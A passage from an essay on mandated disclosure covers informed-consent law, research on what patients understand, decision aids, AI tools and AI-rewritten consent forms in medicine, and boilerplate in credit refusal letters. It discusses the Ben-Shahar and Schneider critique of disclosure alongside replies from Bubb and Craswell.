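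Those ten must still show that a prudent person would have refused the treatment. The court did not want the answer to depend on the patient's testimony, because someone who has suffered the injury will naturally believe she would have refused. A jury would then have to decide whether to believe a guess influenced by hindsight and bitterness.

That worry is fair, but the rule makes many claims very hard to win. Doctors mostly recommend treatments worth their risks, and a prudent person would often accept such a treatment even after hearing everything. A patient is free to refuse surgery for unusual reasons, but if she would have refused and a prudent person would not have, she wins no damages. Whitaker might still have won under this rule, since the test considers a prudent person in her position, which included having only one good eye. The woman who feared a scar would probably lose.

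Jurors can judge for themselves whether a risk would matter to a patient, but they usually need a doctor to testify as an expert on how large the risk was and whether the treatment caused the injury. In Canterbury's case, Spence blamed the paralysis on the patient's existing condition.

Courts elsewhere have been more willing to ask what the actual patient would have done. In *Rogers*, the trial judge accepted that Whitaker would have refused the operation, so causation was never seriously in question, as the High Court of Australia observed in a later case. Montgomery had more trouble proving causation because the trial judge did not believe she would have chosen a cesarean, even though McLellan had testified that she "no doubt" would have. The Supreme Court reversed that finding. McLellan had explained that she stayed silent because informed women would choose differently, and this became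 the best evidence that her silence caused the injury, though few doctors will be so candid.

The House of Lords had gone further in *Chester v Afshar* (2004). A surgeon had not told a patient about a 1 to 2 percent risk of serious harm. She won her case even though she might have agreed to the same operation later, with the same risk.

### Is the use of an AI tool material?

Suppose a man has prostate cancer, and his doctor recommends removing the prostate instead of monitoring the tumor. She explains the surgery and its risks properly, but doesn't tell him that she based the recommendation on an AI system's analysis of his records. I. Glenn Cohen, a law professor at Harvard, used this example in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020) and concluded that American courts generally would not hold her liable for not mentioning the AI.

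Doctors draw on many sources when they recommend a treatment, including half-remembered lectures, journal articles and their last few patients, and nobody expects them to list these. An AI tool may be another of these sources. Cohen thought the argument for telling patients about the AI was stronger if they asked about it, if the system was especially opaque, if it played an unusually large part in the decision, or if the hospital used it to save money rather than to improve care. Even then, he was not sure that courts would require doctors to disclose it.

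In *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025), Michelle Mello, Danton Char and Sonnet Xu gave more weight to what patients say they want. In surveys they cited, about six in ten American adults were uncomfortable with their doctor relying on AI, and about as many strongly wanted to be told. That suggests a reasonable patient might find the use of AI significant. But they did not favor disclosing every tool, since doctors already use software that reads heart tracings without mentioning it. They proposed that health care organizations decide which tools to disclose based on how much harm a tool could do and whether the patient could act on the information.

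The surveys don't settle the legal question, because many people want to know things that would not change their decision, and under *Canterbury* a risk is material only if it bears on whether to accept the treatment. Causation would be even harder to prove. If the prostate patient becomes incontinent, a known risk that his doctor explained, he would have to show that a prudent person would have refused the surgery on learning about the software. His case would be stronger if the tool had a known tendency to recommend surgery for men who did not need it. Then the material fact would be the error rate, and the doctor would not disclose it just by telling him that she had used AI.

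If software reduces ten treatments to four before the doctor looks at them, she may never consider the other six. Under *McCulloch*, the test in British law would still be whether a responsible body of medical opinion supported leaving them out, but the patient would have no way of knowing that a program had already excluded them.

Legislators in two states have acted without waiting for courts to decide. California's AB 3030, as enacted in 2024, requires health care providers to include a notice in messages about a patient's clinical information that they produce with generative AI. The notice must say that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a human. The provider can leave it out if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. The law took effect in January 2025. It concerns communications, so it does not require the prostate patient's doctor to tell him how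 she reached her recommendation.

Texas went further with SB 1188, which took effect in September 2025. As enacted, it requires practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis, including for treatment recommendations based on a patient's records. Practitioners must also review the records the AI creates. Unlike in California, this review does not remove the duty to disclose. A second Texas law, HB 149, took effect in January 2026. It requires health care providers to disclose AI use by the day treatment begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. The notice it describes tells people that they are interacting with an AI system, which suits a chatbot better than software that analyzes records in the background.

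Under SB 1188, the prostate patient would learn that his doctor had used AI. The statute does not require her to say what the system recommended, how often it is wrong or whether she agreed with it.

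## What patients understand after disclosure

Judge Robinson assumed in *Canterbury* that nearly all patients would understand a plain explanation. Researchers have since recorded consultations, questioned patients and tested ways of informing them. Their results suggest that he overestimated how well patients understand, and that many doctors tell them less than he required.

### What researchers measure

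A patient has stable angina, which is chest pain brought on by exertion. Her cardiologist offers percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI), which widens a narrowed heart artery with a small balloon and usually leaves a metal stent to hold it open. For patients like her, PCI relieves pain but does not prevent heart attacks. The cardiologist might tell her this. She might remember it, understand what it means for her and make a choice that fits what she cares about.

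None of these steps guarantees the next. She could repeat his words the next day and still believe that refusing PCI would endanger her life. She could also understand him perfectly, decide, and forget the details by summer, and her consent would still have been sound. If pain is her main concern, she might make the choice that suits her without having understood anything.

| Outcome | How researchers measure it | What they can miss |
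|---|---|---|
| The doctor gave the information | Record the visit and note what comes up | Earlier conversations and leaflets |
| The patient recalls it | Ask her later what the doctor told her | She may have understood it and then forgotten |
| The patient understands it | Ask questions that she can answer only if she has grasped it | Whether anyone ever told her |
| The decision fits her values | Ask what matters most to her and compare it with her choice | Preferences that change with more thought |

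Asking patients whether they understood is a poor substitute for testing them. *Understanding Informed Consent*, a Romanian study that compares patients' comprehension with their own estimates of it, notes that earlier research often found that patients had poor recall and overestimated their understanding. Patients had particular trouble with risks and alternatives, the two subjects that matter most in the court cases.

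### What doctors say

Braddock, Edwards and colleagues (1999), in *Informed Decision Making in Outpatient Practice*, analyzed 3,552 decisions on tapes of 1,057 visits to 124 family doctors, internists and surgeons in Colorado and Oregon. They listened for seven elements: the patient's role in deciding, the nature of the decision, the alternatives, the pros and cons, the uncertainties, a check that the patient understood, and the patient's preference. They expected fewer elements for simpler decisions. For a blood test, the doctor only had to say what the test was for and invite a response, while a decision about surgery required all seven.

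Only 9 percent of the decisions met the standard for completeness, and nearly all of those were simple. None of the 1,478 intermediate decisions, such as starting a new drug, met it, and only one of the 217 complex decisions did.

The seven-element standard is much stricter than the law, so the low scores don't mean that all the doctors were breaking the law. The researchers also applied a looser test, closer to *Canterbury*, which required only a brief mention of the procedure, the alternatives, and the pros and cons. Only 15.2 percent of complex decisions passed. Doctors checked the patient's understanding in 6.9 percent of complex decisions and 1.5 percent of all decisions, and "Does that make sense to you?" counted as a check.

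These figures have some weaknesses. The people coding the tapes often disagreed about whether a doctor had checked understanding, though leaving that element out barely changed the results. Patients who had seen the same doctor for years might have discussed the subject at an earlier visit. The tapes also date from 1993. But *Informed Decision Making for Percutaneous Coronary Intervention for Stable Coronary Disease* (Rothberg, Sivalingam and colleagues, 2015) found much the same in 59 conversations between cardiologists and heart patients from 2008 to 2012. Two conversations included all seven elements, and eight (14 percent) covered the procedure, alternatives and risks.

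### Not told, or not convinced

Most heart patients expect more from percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI) than it can do. *Patients' and cardiologists' perceptions of the benefits of percutaneous coronary intervention* (2010) surveyed 153 patients at one academic hospital who had consented to a heart catheter and possible PCI. Of these patients, 88 percent believed PCI would lower their risk of a heart attack, and nearly three-quarters thought they would probably have one within five years without PCI. But 63 percent of their cardiologists, given hypothetical cases, said the benefit was limited to relieving symptoms.

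The survey had little information about what the cardiologists had told these patients, so it couldn't show whether the patients had missed the message or never received it. Goff, Mazor and colleagues later examined 40 recorded consultations in *How cardiologists present the benefits of percutaneous coronary interventions to patients* (2014). Cardiologists described the benefit accurately in 5 percent of them, overstated it outright in 13 percent and by implication in 35 percent.

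Rothberg, Scherer and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Information Presentation on Beliefs*, then tested what happens when the doctor does say it. They asked 1,257 volunteers over 50 to imagine having mild angina and seeing a cardiologist. Each read one of three randomly assigned versions of the visit.

| What the cardiologist said about heart attacks | Believed PCI prevents them | Chose PCI |
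|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.0% | 69.4% |
| PCI does not reduce the risk | 38.7% | 48.7% |
| PCI does not reduce the risk, and why | 30.6% | 45.7% |

The volunteers in the top row held the false belief without any encouragement, presumably because opening a blocked artery sounds like it would prevent a heart attack. A single sentence cut the error nearly in half, and an explanation reduced it a little more. Together with the recordings, this suggests that much of patients' ignorance about PCI comes from doctors not mentioning the point. But almost four in ten volunteers still believed the opposite after reading a plain statement of the truth. Under *Canterbury*, a real doctor who made that statement would have met his duty to disclose the point to all of them. Frightened patients in a short consultation might do worse than volunteers reading at home.

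The false belief also affected people's choices. In the recorded conversations, Rothberg and colleagues found that the odds of declining the procedure roughly tripled with each additional element the conversation covered. That could partly reflect reluctant patients asking more questions. The experiment avoids this problem because it assigned the information at random.

### Chemotherapy and the hope of a cure

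Weeks, Catalano and colleagues (2012), in *Patients' Expectations about Effects of Chemotherapy for Advanced Cancer*, studied 1,193 Americans who had chosen chemotherapy for lung or colorectal cancer that had spread. Chemotherapy can extend such patients' lives by weeks or months and may ease their symptoms, but it does not cure them. Interviewers asked the patients how likely they had thought a cure was after talking with their doctors. Sixty-nine percent of those with lung cancer and 81 percent of those with colorectal cancer gave an answer other than "not at all likely."

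Patients who thought their doctors communicated well were more often wrong. Among lung cancer patients, 74 percent of those who gave their doctors a perfect score for communication answered inaccurately, compared with 61 percent of those who gave the lowest scores. For colorectal cancer, the figures were 85 and 72 percent. Perhaps patients like doctors who leave them some hope. Whatever the reason, a hospital that judges its consent conversations by patient satisfaction may be rewarding doctors whose patients understand less.

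Weeks and colleagues had no recordings, so they could not tell what the doctors had said. They also could not tell how many patients knew the truth but would not say it to an interviewer. The wording of the question matters too, because "a little likely" and "don't know" both counted as inaccurate. Researchers who ask about the aim of treatment get more realistic answers. In *Patient and Clinician Perspectives on Clinically-Meaningful Outcomes in Advanced Pancreatic Cancer*, only a few patients thought the aim was a cure. In *Patients and family caregivers report high treatment expectations during palliative chemotherapy*, a small study, 28 percent of patients under 70 and 7 percent of older patients expected a cure.

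Many of these patients may therefore have known that their doctors were trying to control the cancer and still have held on to a small chance of a cure, so the 2012 figures don't show that most were counting on one. But even a small chance can decide whether a patient accepts treatment. Weeks and colleagues cite earlier research in which cancer patients said they would accept toxic treatment for a 1 percent chance of a cure, but not for a substantially longer life without a cure.

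### How hard the forms are to read

Researchers often study consent forms because forms are easy to collect. The usual measure is the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which estimates the years of American schooling a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

A form's reading grade depends only on the length of its sentences and words. "The stent will not prevent a heart attack" and "The stent will prevent a heart attack" both score 2.3. A good grade is therefore no evidence that the form is true, and only weak evidence that a patient will understand it, since short medical terms can be just as obscure as long ones.

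Even with that caution, consent forms score poorly on readability. *Readability Standards for Informed-Consent Forms as Compared with Actual Readability* (Paasche-Orlow, Taylor and Brancati, 2003) checked the websites of 114 US medical schools for the sample wording that their ethics boards offered to researchers. The wording averaged a grade 10.6 reading level, while about half of American adults read at or below the eighth-grade level. Sixty-one schools had set a specific grade as a limit, and only 8 percent of those met it. Paasche-Orlow and colleagues were able to write the key points at a fourth-grade level, so the subject matter did not require the harder wording.

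Those forms were for people volunteering for medical studies, but forms for ordinary treatment seem no easier to read. A study of forms from 104 US hospitals, summarized by NEJM Journal Watch, found that they were written at an 11th-grade level on average. The American Medical Association recommends a sixth-grade level. Every form had space to list the risks and alternatives, so much depended on what the doctor wrote there.

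### What improves understanding

More time with the doctor may not be enough, because the doctor can use it for other things. Braddock and colleagues found no significant link between the length of a visit and how completely the doctor and patient discussed a decision.

A more promising method is teach-back, in which the doctor asks the patient to explain the treatment in her own words. The angina patient can answer "yes" to "Does that make sense?" while believing that PCI will save her life. If she has to explain what PCI will do for her, the cardiologist hears the mistake and can correct it. *Assessment of the Factors Influencing the Patient's Comprehension of the Informed Consent*, a study of patients having procedures for pain, cites several studies in which teach-back or similar testing significantly improved patients' knowledge and satisfaction.

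The evidence is strongest for decision aids, which are leaflets, videos or websites that present the options, give the evidence on benefits and harms, and help patients decide which of these matter most to them. In *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical research, combined 209 randomized trials with 107,698 participants. The trials covered 71 decisions and compared aids with usual care, which could mean general information or nothing.

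| Outcome | Effect of a decision aid (95% confidence interval) | Trials | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 11.9 points higher (10.6 to 13.2) | 107 | High |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as likely (1.61 to 2.34) | 25 | High |
| Patient passive, clinician in control | 0.72 times as likely (0.59 to 0.88) | 21 | High |
| Informed choice that fits the patient's values | 1.75 times as likely (1.44 to 2.13) | 21 | Moderate |
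| Regret about the decision | No difference | 22 | High |

These are good results, but an aid does not make most patients well informed. If patients score 55 out of 100 without an aid, they would score about 67 with one. If 30 in 100 have an accurate idea of the risks without an aid, about 58 would with one, and 42 still would not.

The finding on regret is less discouraging than it seems, because regret depends heavily on how the treatment turned out, and a patient who never heard of an alternative is unlikely to regret not choosing it.

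In *Montgomery*, the UK Supreme Court considered the complaint that consultations are too short for this kind of disclosure. The review also found that visits were no longer than usual when patients used an aid before seeing the doctor, and a minute and a half longer when they used it during the visit.

### Washington's reward for using decision aids

In 2007, Washington State gave doctors a legal incentive to use these aids. Under the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 7.70.060*, a signed consent form with the required contents is evidence that the patient gave informed consent, and a patient who sues must show that she probably did not. If she instead signed an acknowledgment that she and her doctor made the decision together using a certified decision aid, she needs "clear and convincing evidence" that she did not give informed consent, which is a considerably higher standard. Doctors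 who don't use the aids aren't penalized under the statute, because a patient can't use that choice as evidence against them.

The acknowledgment must state that the patient understands the risks, alternatives and uncertainties, but nobody has to test whether this is true. The statute rewards a method that improves understanding on average, but treats a signature as strong proof of understanding in each case. Some patients will sign even though the aid did not help them understand, and the law makes it harder for them to sue than if they had signed an ordinary form.

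For years the incentive had no practical effect, because the stronger protection required a certified aid and no national organization had yet certified one, according to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report ESHB 2318* (2011). The legislature amended the law in 2012 to let the state certify aids itself. The state began accepting them in April 2016, nine years after the original law, according to the Washington State Health Care Authority's *Patient decision aid (PDA) certification process*, and no other state certifies them. By January 2024, the Washington State Health Care Authority (2024) had certified 44 aids, including 24 on end-of-life care.

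The 2007 legislation also ordered a trial of decision aids in clinics. According to the Washington State Legislature's *Shared decision-making demonstration project* (2020), the evaluation had to cover patients' understanding and whether their care matched their values. The figures people usually cite from Washington measure surgery rates and costs instead. They come from Group Health, a health system that introduced video aids for patients with hip and knee arthritis in 2009. The Group Health Research Institute's *Introducing decision aids may lower surgery for arthritis* (2012) describes a comparison of 9,515 patients from before and after the change. Over six months, hip replacements fell by 26 percent, knee replacements by 38 percent and the cost of care by 12 to 21 percent.

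It is hard to know how much of this the videos caused. The comparison group was seen between January 2007 and July 2008, according to the Commonwealth Fund, which paid for most of the study, and the later patients decided during and just after a severe recession. Fierce Healthcare reported that only 41 percent of eligible hip patients and 28 percent of eligible knee patients used an aid. With so few knee patients using one, the videos alone seem unlikely to explain a 38 percent drop in knee replacements, although the program may also have changed how surgeons talked to all their patients.

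Fewer operations are not necessarily better, because a patient who wisely avoids a knee replacement counts the same in these figures as one who needs it but is scared off. The National Academy of Medicine's *Creating a culture to promote shared decision making at Group Health* (2013) reports that more than 95 percent of members surveyed said the aids had helped them understand their condition and options, but they were judging their own understanding.

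The results also don't show what the statute achieved. Group Health's doctors could not have earned the stronger legal protection in 2009, because there were no certified aids to use. They were also on salary, with no bonus for operating more, and the organization's leaders already believed in the aids. Doctors elsewhere may need more persuading. In *Patient Decision Aids Improve Patient Safety and Reduce Medical Liability Risk*, Pope (2022) argued that it was still "time to move" the aids from research into practice, and proposed that malpractice insurers offer discounts to doctors who use them.

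### Whether the law changes what doctors do

Researchers could find out whether the legal test affects patients' understanding by measuring that understanding before and after a court replaces the professional test with the reasonable-patient test. The studies of consultations and forms offer only indirect evidence.

The researchers selected the doctors in the 1993 recordings partly by their legal history, and half had faced two or more malpractice claims. These doctors had good reason to know that patients sue, yet complete discussions were rare in the group as a whole. However, many of the claims may have had nothing to do with consent, and doctors who had never faced a claim might have done even worse.

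There is better evidence that supervision has some effect. In the 2003 study of research forms, 52 of the medical schools had come under federal oversight because of signs that they were breaking research rules. Their wording averaged a grade 10.2 reading level, compared with 10.9 at the other schools. The average was 9.8 at schools where oversight had started before they posted their wording. Ten years later, *Readability of Consent Form Templates* (Paasche-Orlow, Brancati and colleagues, 2013) found that more than two-thirds of the schools that regulators had investigated had improved by at least half a grade, compared with fewer than half of the others. These gains are small, and the wording still generally missed the schools' own targets. The gains are also only in readability, and nobody tested whether volunteers at the investigated schools understood any more.

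### Consent forms rewritten by AI

Language models can rewrite a consent form in seconds, and they usually make it easier to read. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, a review of the research, describes a study in which GPT-4 rewrote forms from 15 academic medical centers and lowered their median reading grade level from 13.9 to 8.9. Five new forms written by the model and reviewed by professionals averaged 6.7. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Readability and Quality*, ChatGPT made plastic surgery forms about three grades easier without being given a target level.

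The results on accuracy are more mixed. In one study in the review, an early version of ChatGPT described six operations more completely and accurately than surgeons' own documents did. *Large Language Model–Assisted Surgical Consent Forms in Non-English Language* tested ChatGPT-4o on editing existing liver surgery forms from seven South Korean hospitals and medical schools. The edited forms were much easier to read, but according to the review, specialists rated their descriptions of risk lower than those in the originals. Some of what made the originals hard to read was probably information that patients needed.

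A test in Beijing had nearly the opposite result. In *Quality, readability, and information fidelity*, the model DeepSeek-V4-pro wrote consent texts about targeted drugs for 70 rheumatology patients, using their anonymized case details. Three specialists compared these with the texts the patients' doctors had written, without knowing which were which. They preferred the model's texts, giving them a median quality score of 60 against 50 for the doctors', and rated them higher on risks, benefits and alternatives. But the model's texts were slightly harder to read, and 27.1 percent of them contained invented information, compared with none of the doctors'.

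A high average score doesn't help a patient whose consent form includes something the model made up. She would have trouble noticing the error, since an invented risk reads as smoothly as a real one. A doctor who knows the case could catch it if he reads the whole text and doesn't trust it just because it looks more thorough than his own.

None of the review's studies of AI-written surgical documents showed that patients understood more. Easier wording may well help, but the PCI experiment is a reason to test this on people, because a third or more of its volunteers still held a false belief after reading a plain correction. Washington's statute treats a signed form as evidence of informed consent if it describes the treatment, its risks and the alternatives in language the patient could reasonably be expected to understand, and it does not require a human to have written the form.

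## Boilerplate, and the effect of the duty on institutions

Boilerplate is standard wording that meets a duty to explain but gives the reader little information about her own case. One test is whether the sender could truthfully give the same text to most people in the same position. "You did not meet our credit standards" fits everyone a lender turns down. "Bankruptcy" is also standard wording, printed on the CFPB's sample form, but it isn't boilerplate. If a lender refuses 1,000 people and 40 of them have been bankrupt, it is true of only those 40.

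The answer depends on what counts as the same position. A surgeon can give every laminectomy patient the same warning about paralysis, because the risk is much the same for all of them. The warning would become boilerplate if she also gave it to patients having other operations. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) describes a unit at the University of Michigan's hospital that used a single consent statement for all its varied procedures and gave it to patients just before their procedure began.

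Standard wording is sometimes appropriate. Everyone refused because of a credit report has the same right to a free copy of the report, so nobody would gain from a personalized statement of that right. Reasons that apply to nearly everyone are a harder case. A lender to students might turn down 1,000 applicants, 900 of them for "limited credit experience." This reason is boilerplate by the test, but it may be the accurate principal reason for all 900. To tell them more, the lender would have to state how much experience it wanted, which Regulation B does not require.

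### Where boilerplate comes from

In lending, much of the boilerplate comes from the regulator. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, observed that lenders don't have to take their reasons from the sample form, but most do because proper use of the form protects them from liability. When the CFPB objected in 2023 to lenders marking broad reasons on that form, a law firm complained on its blog, Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, of an "enormous difference" between the detail the agency now wanted and the generic phrases it had itself printed. The complaint was fair, because lenders had learned how specific to be from the CFPB's own examples.

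Official wording does have advantages, as the American police warning about the right to silence shows. Courts fixed what police must tell a suspect, but police forces wrote their own versions. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite surveys that found 945 different warnings in 638 jurisdictions, ranging from 21 to 408 words. A fifth of them were below a sixth-grade reading level, while 2 percent required some college education. A suspect's chance of understanding his rights therefore depended partly on where the police arrested him.

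Fear of liability also produces boilerplate, though it affects doctors and lenders differently. A patient sues over the risk her doctor left out, so the doctor's safest course is to list every risk, even if the form becomes too long to read. Ben-Shahar and Schneider list 26 side effects of aspirin, from heartburn to a ruptured stomach wall, and ask which of them a doctor should mention. A lender has more to fear from what it includes, because each detail in a refusal letter is something an applicant's lawyer could show to be wrong. A cautious lender will therefore probably prefer a few broad words, which make the letter too short to be useful.

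Trade secrecy is a third cause, but there is little evidence for it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider quote the president of an association of health plans, who said the plans could not fully disclose how they paid their doctors because there were over 100,000 ways to do it and the systems were "very proprietary." Lenders have less need of this excuse because Regulation B already lets them withhold their thresholds and the number of points each factor earns. Companies rely on trade secrecy more when Europeans ask for the data held on them.

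Tailoring an explanation also takes work, especially when the rule behind the decision is strange. Selbst and Barocas repeat an example from Winnie Taylor's 1980 article, a real scoring system that awarded these points for time at the applicant's present address.

| Time at present address | Points |
|---|---|
| Less than 6 months | 39 |
| 6 months to 1 year 5 months | 30 |
| 1½ years to 3 years 5 months | 27 |
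| 7½ years | Back to 39 |

An applicant who had lived in her apartment for two years got 27 points. If the lender cited "length of residence," she would assume that she had to stay longer, but she would need another five and a half years to get as many points as someone who had moved in last month. A lender could explain this in a short paragraph. As Selbst and Barocas point out, explaining every factor this way would probably overwhelm her, and simplifying would leave something out. Most lenders avoid the problem by printing only the name of the factor.

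Finally, lawmakers add duties to disclose more readily than they remove them. After each scandal, somebody can point to a fact that would have helped the victim. Requiring companies to disclose that fact costs the government almost nothing, and companies seldom fight hard because they prefer disclosure to stricter rules. Lawmakers consider these requirements one at a time, so nobody asks whether people can cope with all of them together. Ben-Shahar and Schneider call this the accumulation problem. In their later book, they counted 49 disclosure documents at a typical mortgage closing, according to Bubb's (2015) review, *TMI?*. Each new document takes attention from the others, including any that the borrower should read.

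Credit refusal letters mostly don't have this last problem. The CFPB discourages lenders from giving more than four reasons, and it reduced the detail it asks for when it withdrew its circulars in 2025. The boilerplate in these letters is short, and exists mainly because of the safe harbor and because lenders may lawfully omit some information.

### The argument for abandoning mandated disclosure

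The law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider think better drafting cannot solve this. Ben-Shahar (2014), summarizing their book *More Than You Wanted to Know*, wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good." They argue that people do not read disclosures, that those who do cannot use them, and that lawmakers respond to each failure by requiring more. They conclude that the law should presume against mandated disclosure, even before anyone has found a replacement. They point out that doctors were right to give up bloodletting although they had no cure to replace it.

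Replying to critics in The Regulatory Review's *Response to Disclosurites* (2015), they limited their argument to laws that require one party to a transaction to inform the other so that he can decide well. They did not object to laws against fraud or to companies' reports to regulators. Their argument therefore applies most directly to informed consent, and less directly to a refusal letter, which explains a decision the lender has already made.

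Ben-Shahar and Schneider have plenty of evidence that people don't read disclosures. Richard Posner, a federal judge and legal scholar, said of the papers for his own home loan, "I didn't read, I just signed." Ben-Shahar and Schneider think this is sensible, since studying every document would leave little time for anything else. Many people also dislike making hard decisions. In one study they cite, patients scored 80 out of 100 for wanting information but only 33 for wanting to make their own medical decisions. The first score is a problem for their argument, because it suggests that patients value information even when they would rather leave the choice to a doctor.

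Bubb replies that disclosure can work on people who barely read it. When New York required chain restaurants to post calorie counts, average calories per Starbucks purchase fell by 6 percent. Customers' knowledge of the calories in their food did not measurably improve, but more of them mentioned calories, health or nutrition as a reason for their choice. The counts had apparently reminded them of something they already cared about. This argument works well for menu labels but is weak for refusal letters, since an applicant hardly needs reminding that she wants credit. A better reply for credit is that a person who has just been refused has an obvious reason to read the letter. Even so, fewer than half of the rejected card applicants in the U.S. News survey said they had read it.

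Some economists argue that a few careful readers can protect everyone, because a company that wants their business must offer decent terms to all its customers. Ben-Shahar and Schneider answer that companies can treat careful readers separately. The cable company Comcast, for instance, let customers opt out of its arbitration clause only if they notified the company, which few people would do without reading the clause. The economists' argument is even weaker for refusal letters, because each letter concerns a single applicant and her careful reading doesn't help the next person.

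It is harder to say whether people can use what they read. Ben-Shahar and Schneider observe that a doctor or banker has seen hundreds of similar cases and recognizes what matters in a new one, and that a leaflet can't convey this experience. The research on consent gives their view considerable support. They accept that some disclosures improve understanding, but say that people still fall far short of what they need for a good decision.

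Craswell (2013), in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, agreed with "roughly 85%" of their 2011 article but thought this step was unsound. He complained that they never fix a standard for success, and that every disclosure fails if the standard is high enough. He asked how much society should be willing to spend to improve the decisions of 14 percent of consumers. That is the right question to ask about the decision aids in the Cochrane review. They take up little of a doctor's time, so they may be well worth having even if they leave most patients poorly informed.

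Reformers usually want to make disclosures simpler. In their 2015 reply, Ben-Shahar and Schneider said a generation of attempts had hardly helped, because the underlying choices are complicated. Schwarcz (2014), in *Ben-Shahar & Schneider Symposium Part IX*, found them persuasive on most points but too pessimistic about modern designs, such as the CFPB's mortgage form. Simple disclosures can also mislead. Bar-Gill (2021), in *Smart disclosure*, warned that people may draw false conclusions from a single grade or percentage, or give too much weight to whatever the law makes prominent. Refusal letters usually contain too little information. They need less simplifying than mortgage disclosures because the lender only has to name a few facts about one applicant.

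The claim that lawmakers keep adding requirements is the best supported of the three as a description. Congress passed a law on loan disclosures in 1968, passed another to simplify them in 1980, and heard the same complaints after the 2008 financial crisis. Bubb accepts this history but not the presumption against disclosure that Ben-Shahar and Schneider draw from it. He would test each requirement separately and expects many to fail.

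Bubb's best example is restaurant hygiene. One well-known study found that food-borne illness fell by 20 percent after Los Angeles made restaurants display their inspection grades. A later study of San Diego and New York found no health benefit. Nearly every restaurant in San Diego got an A, and a New York restaurant's score in one year did little to predict its score at later inspections. Ben-Shahar and Schneider conclude that accurate grades are hard to produce. Bubb asks what Los Angeles did differently, which seems more useful, since a city can fix its inspections. He is also skeptical of disclosure's enthusiasts. In a 2007 book, Fung, Graham and Weil judged six of the eight disclosure policies they examined closely to be at least moderately effective, but Bubb doubts that the success rate is nearly so high in general.

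Ben-Shahar and Schneider expect that markets would supply a good deal of information even if no law required it. But Bubb recounts that before the United States required nutrition labels, makers of salad dressing typically labeled their low-fat products and left the high-fat ones unlabeled. Once labels became mandatory, sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly. Before 1976, lenders also had no legal duty to give reasons for their decisions, and few did.

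### Effects on the lender before anyone reads the letter

A lender that must give its reasons for every refusal has to be able to identify them. That may affect which model it builds, which factors it uses and what records it keeps. If so, the duty could provide most of its benefit even when nobody reads the letters. The Senate committee's argument about discrimination was one version of this claim.

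Ben-Shahar and Schneider hardly discuss this possibility. Their 2010 paper mentions in passing that disclosure may make companies behave more efficiently, but the indirect benefits it examines are careful readers and public education. Craswell draws the distinction they omit, between static disclosures, which help consumers choose among the products on offer, and dynamic disclosures, which give sellers a reason to improve those products. A disclosure can prompt sellers to improve their products even if it doesn't help consumers choose, so a survey showing that few people read it does not settle whether it works.

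Restaurant grades are dynamic in this sense, because an owner who fears a C will clean the kitchen before the inspector arrives. But owners fear a C because diners can see it and eat somewhere else. Borrowers don't choose lenders by their refusal letters, so the pressure on lenders has to come from lawyers and regulators. Eric Orts, a professor at the Wharton School, suggested in The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* that a company may start to examine itself simply because it has to collect the information. Deeks (2019) similarly expected that if judges demanded explainable AI from government agencies, agency heads would "presumably" insist that their staff use it, to be ready for lawsuits. Both accounts are plausible, but neither is evidence about lenders.

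In *Giving Reasons* (1995), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explained why giving a reason might constrain the person who gives it. He argued that a reason is always more general than the decision it supports. If a lender tells an applicant that it refused her because she has been in her job for only four months, it implies that four months is too short for other applicants too, a commitment it would not have made by refusing her without a reason. An examiner who finds that the lender approved someone with three months in a job and an otherwise similar file can then ask why.

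Boilerplate weakens this effect, and the same vague wording makes the notice useless to the applicant. A lender that writes only "length of employment" has not said how long is long enough, so it can treat the next applicant differently without contradicting its letter. An examiner can still compare the lender's files, but the letter adds little to that comparison.

Psychologists have tested whether people reason better when they expect to justify themselves. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments and found that people thought more carefully and self-critically if they learned before making up their minds that they would have to explain their judgment. It also helped if the audience was well informed, cared about accuracy and about how people reached their judgments, and had views that people could not guess. People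 who knew what the audience wanted to hear tended to say it. Those who learned only afterward that they had to explain themselves tended to defend what they had already decided.

Lenders meet the timing condition, since they know about the duty when they design their models. The rejected applicant is a poor audience by these standards, because she knows almost nothing about the model and cares mostly about the outcome. A bank examiner is a much better one. But the CFPB has published the phrases it will accept, so a lender can aim for those. The experiments studied individuals making judgments, usually in a laboratory, and a company with a compliance department may respond quite differently.

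### Evidence from lenders' models

Selbst and Barocas offer the most direct support for the idea that the duty has shaped lenders' models. They wrote in 2018 that modern credit systems did not appear to be very complex, which they thought was "likely due to" ECOA and the FCRA. Lenders tended to use factors with an intuitive connection to default, such as past payments. If Selbst and Barocas are right, the law kept American credit scoring fairly simple while other industries were adopting models that nobody could interpret.

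They inferred this but did not test it. Past payments predict future payments well, so a lender with no duty to explain might rely on them too. Simple models may also have been accurate enough, as the Duke group's entry in the FICO contest suggests. And lenders were using points scorecards, like the retailer's in the Senate report, before Congress required reasons.

Taylor's example counts against the idea that the duty quickly made lenders simplify. She described the residence rule, with its falling and rising points, four years after Congress passed the amendments. The rule's designers evidently did not see having to write "length of residence" as a reason to smooth out the points.

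Many lenders that have recently adopted machine learning meet the duty by adding explanation software to a model they have already chosen. An industry now supplies this software. In an opinion article in American Banker's *Machine learning*, one vendor, Zest AI, criticized common methods because they explain refusals using imaginary applicants who could never exist, and recommended its own method based on Shapley values. Zest had tried this method with First National Bank of Omaha and others at a CFPB event on improving notices. Its claim that Shapley methods accurately identify the principal reasons every time is too strong, because they are known to sometimes rank an irrelevant factor above a real one. But the article is decent evidence that lenders will pay for a way to produce reasons. Barocas and colleagues likewise noted that businesses have well-developed procedures for generating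 notices.

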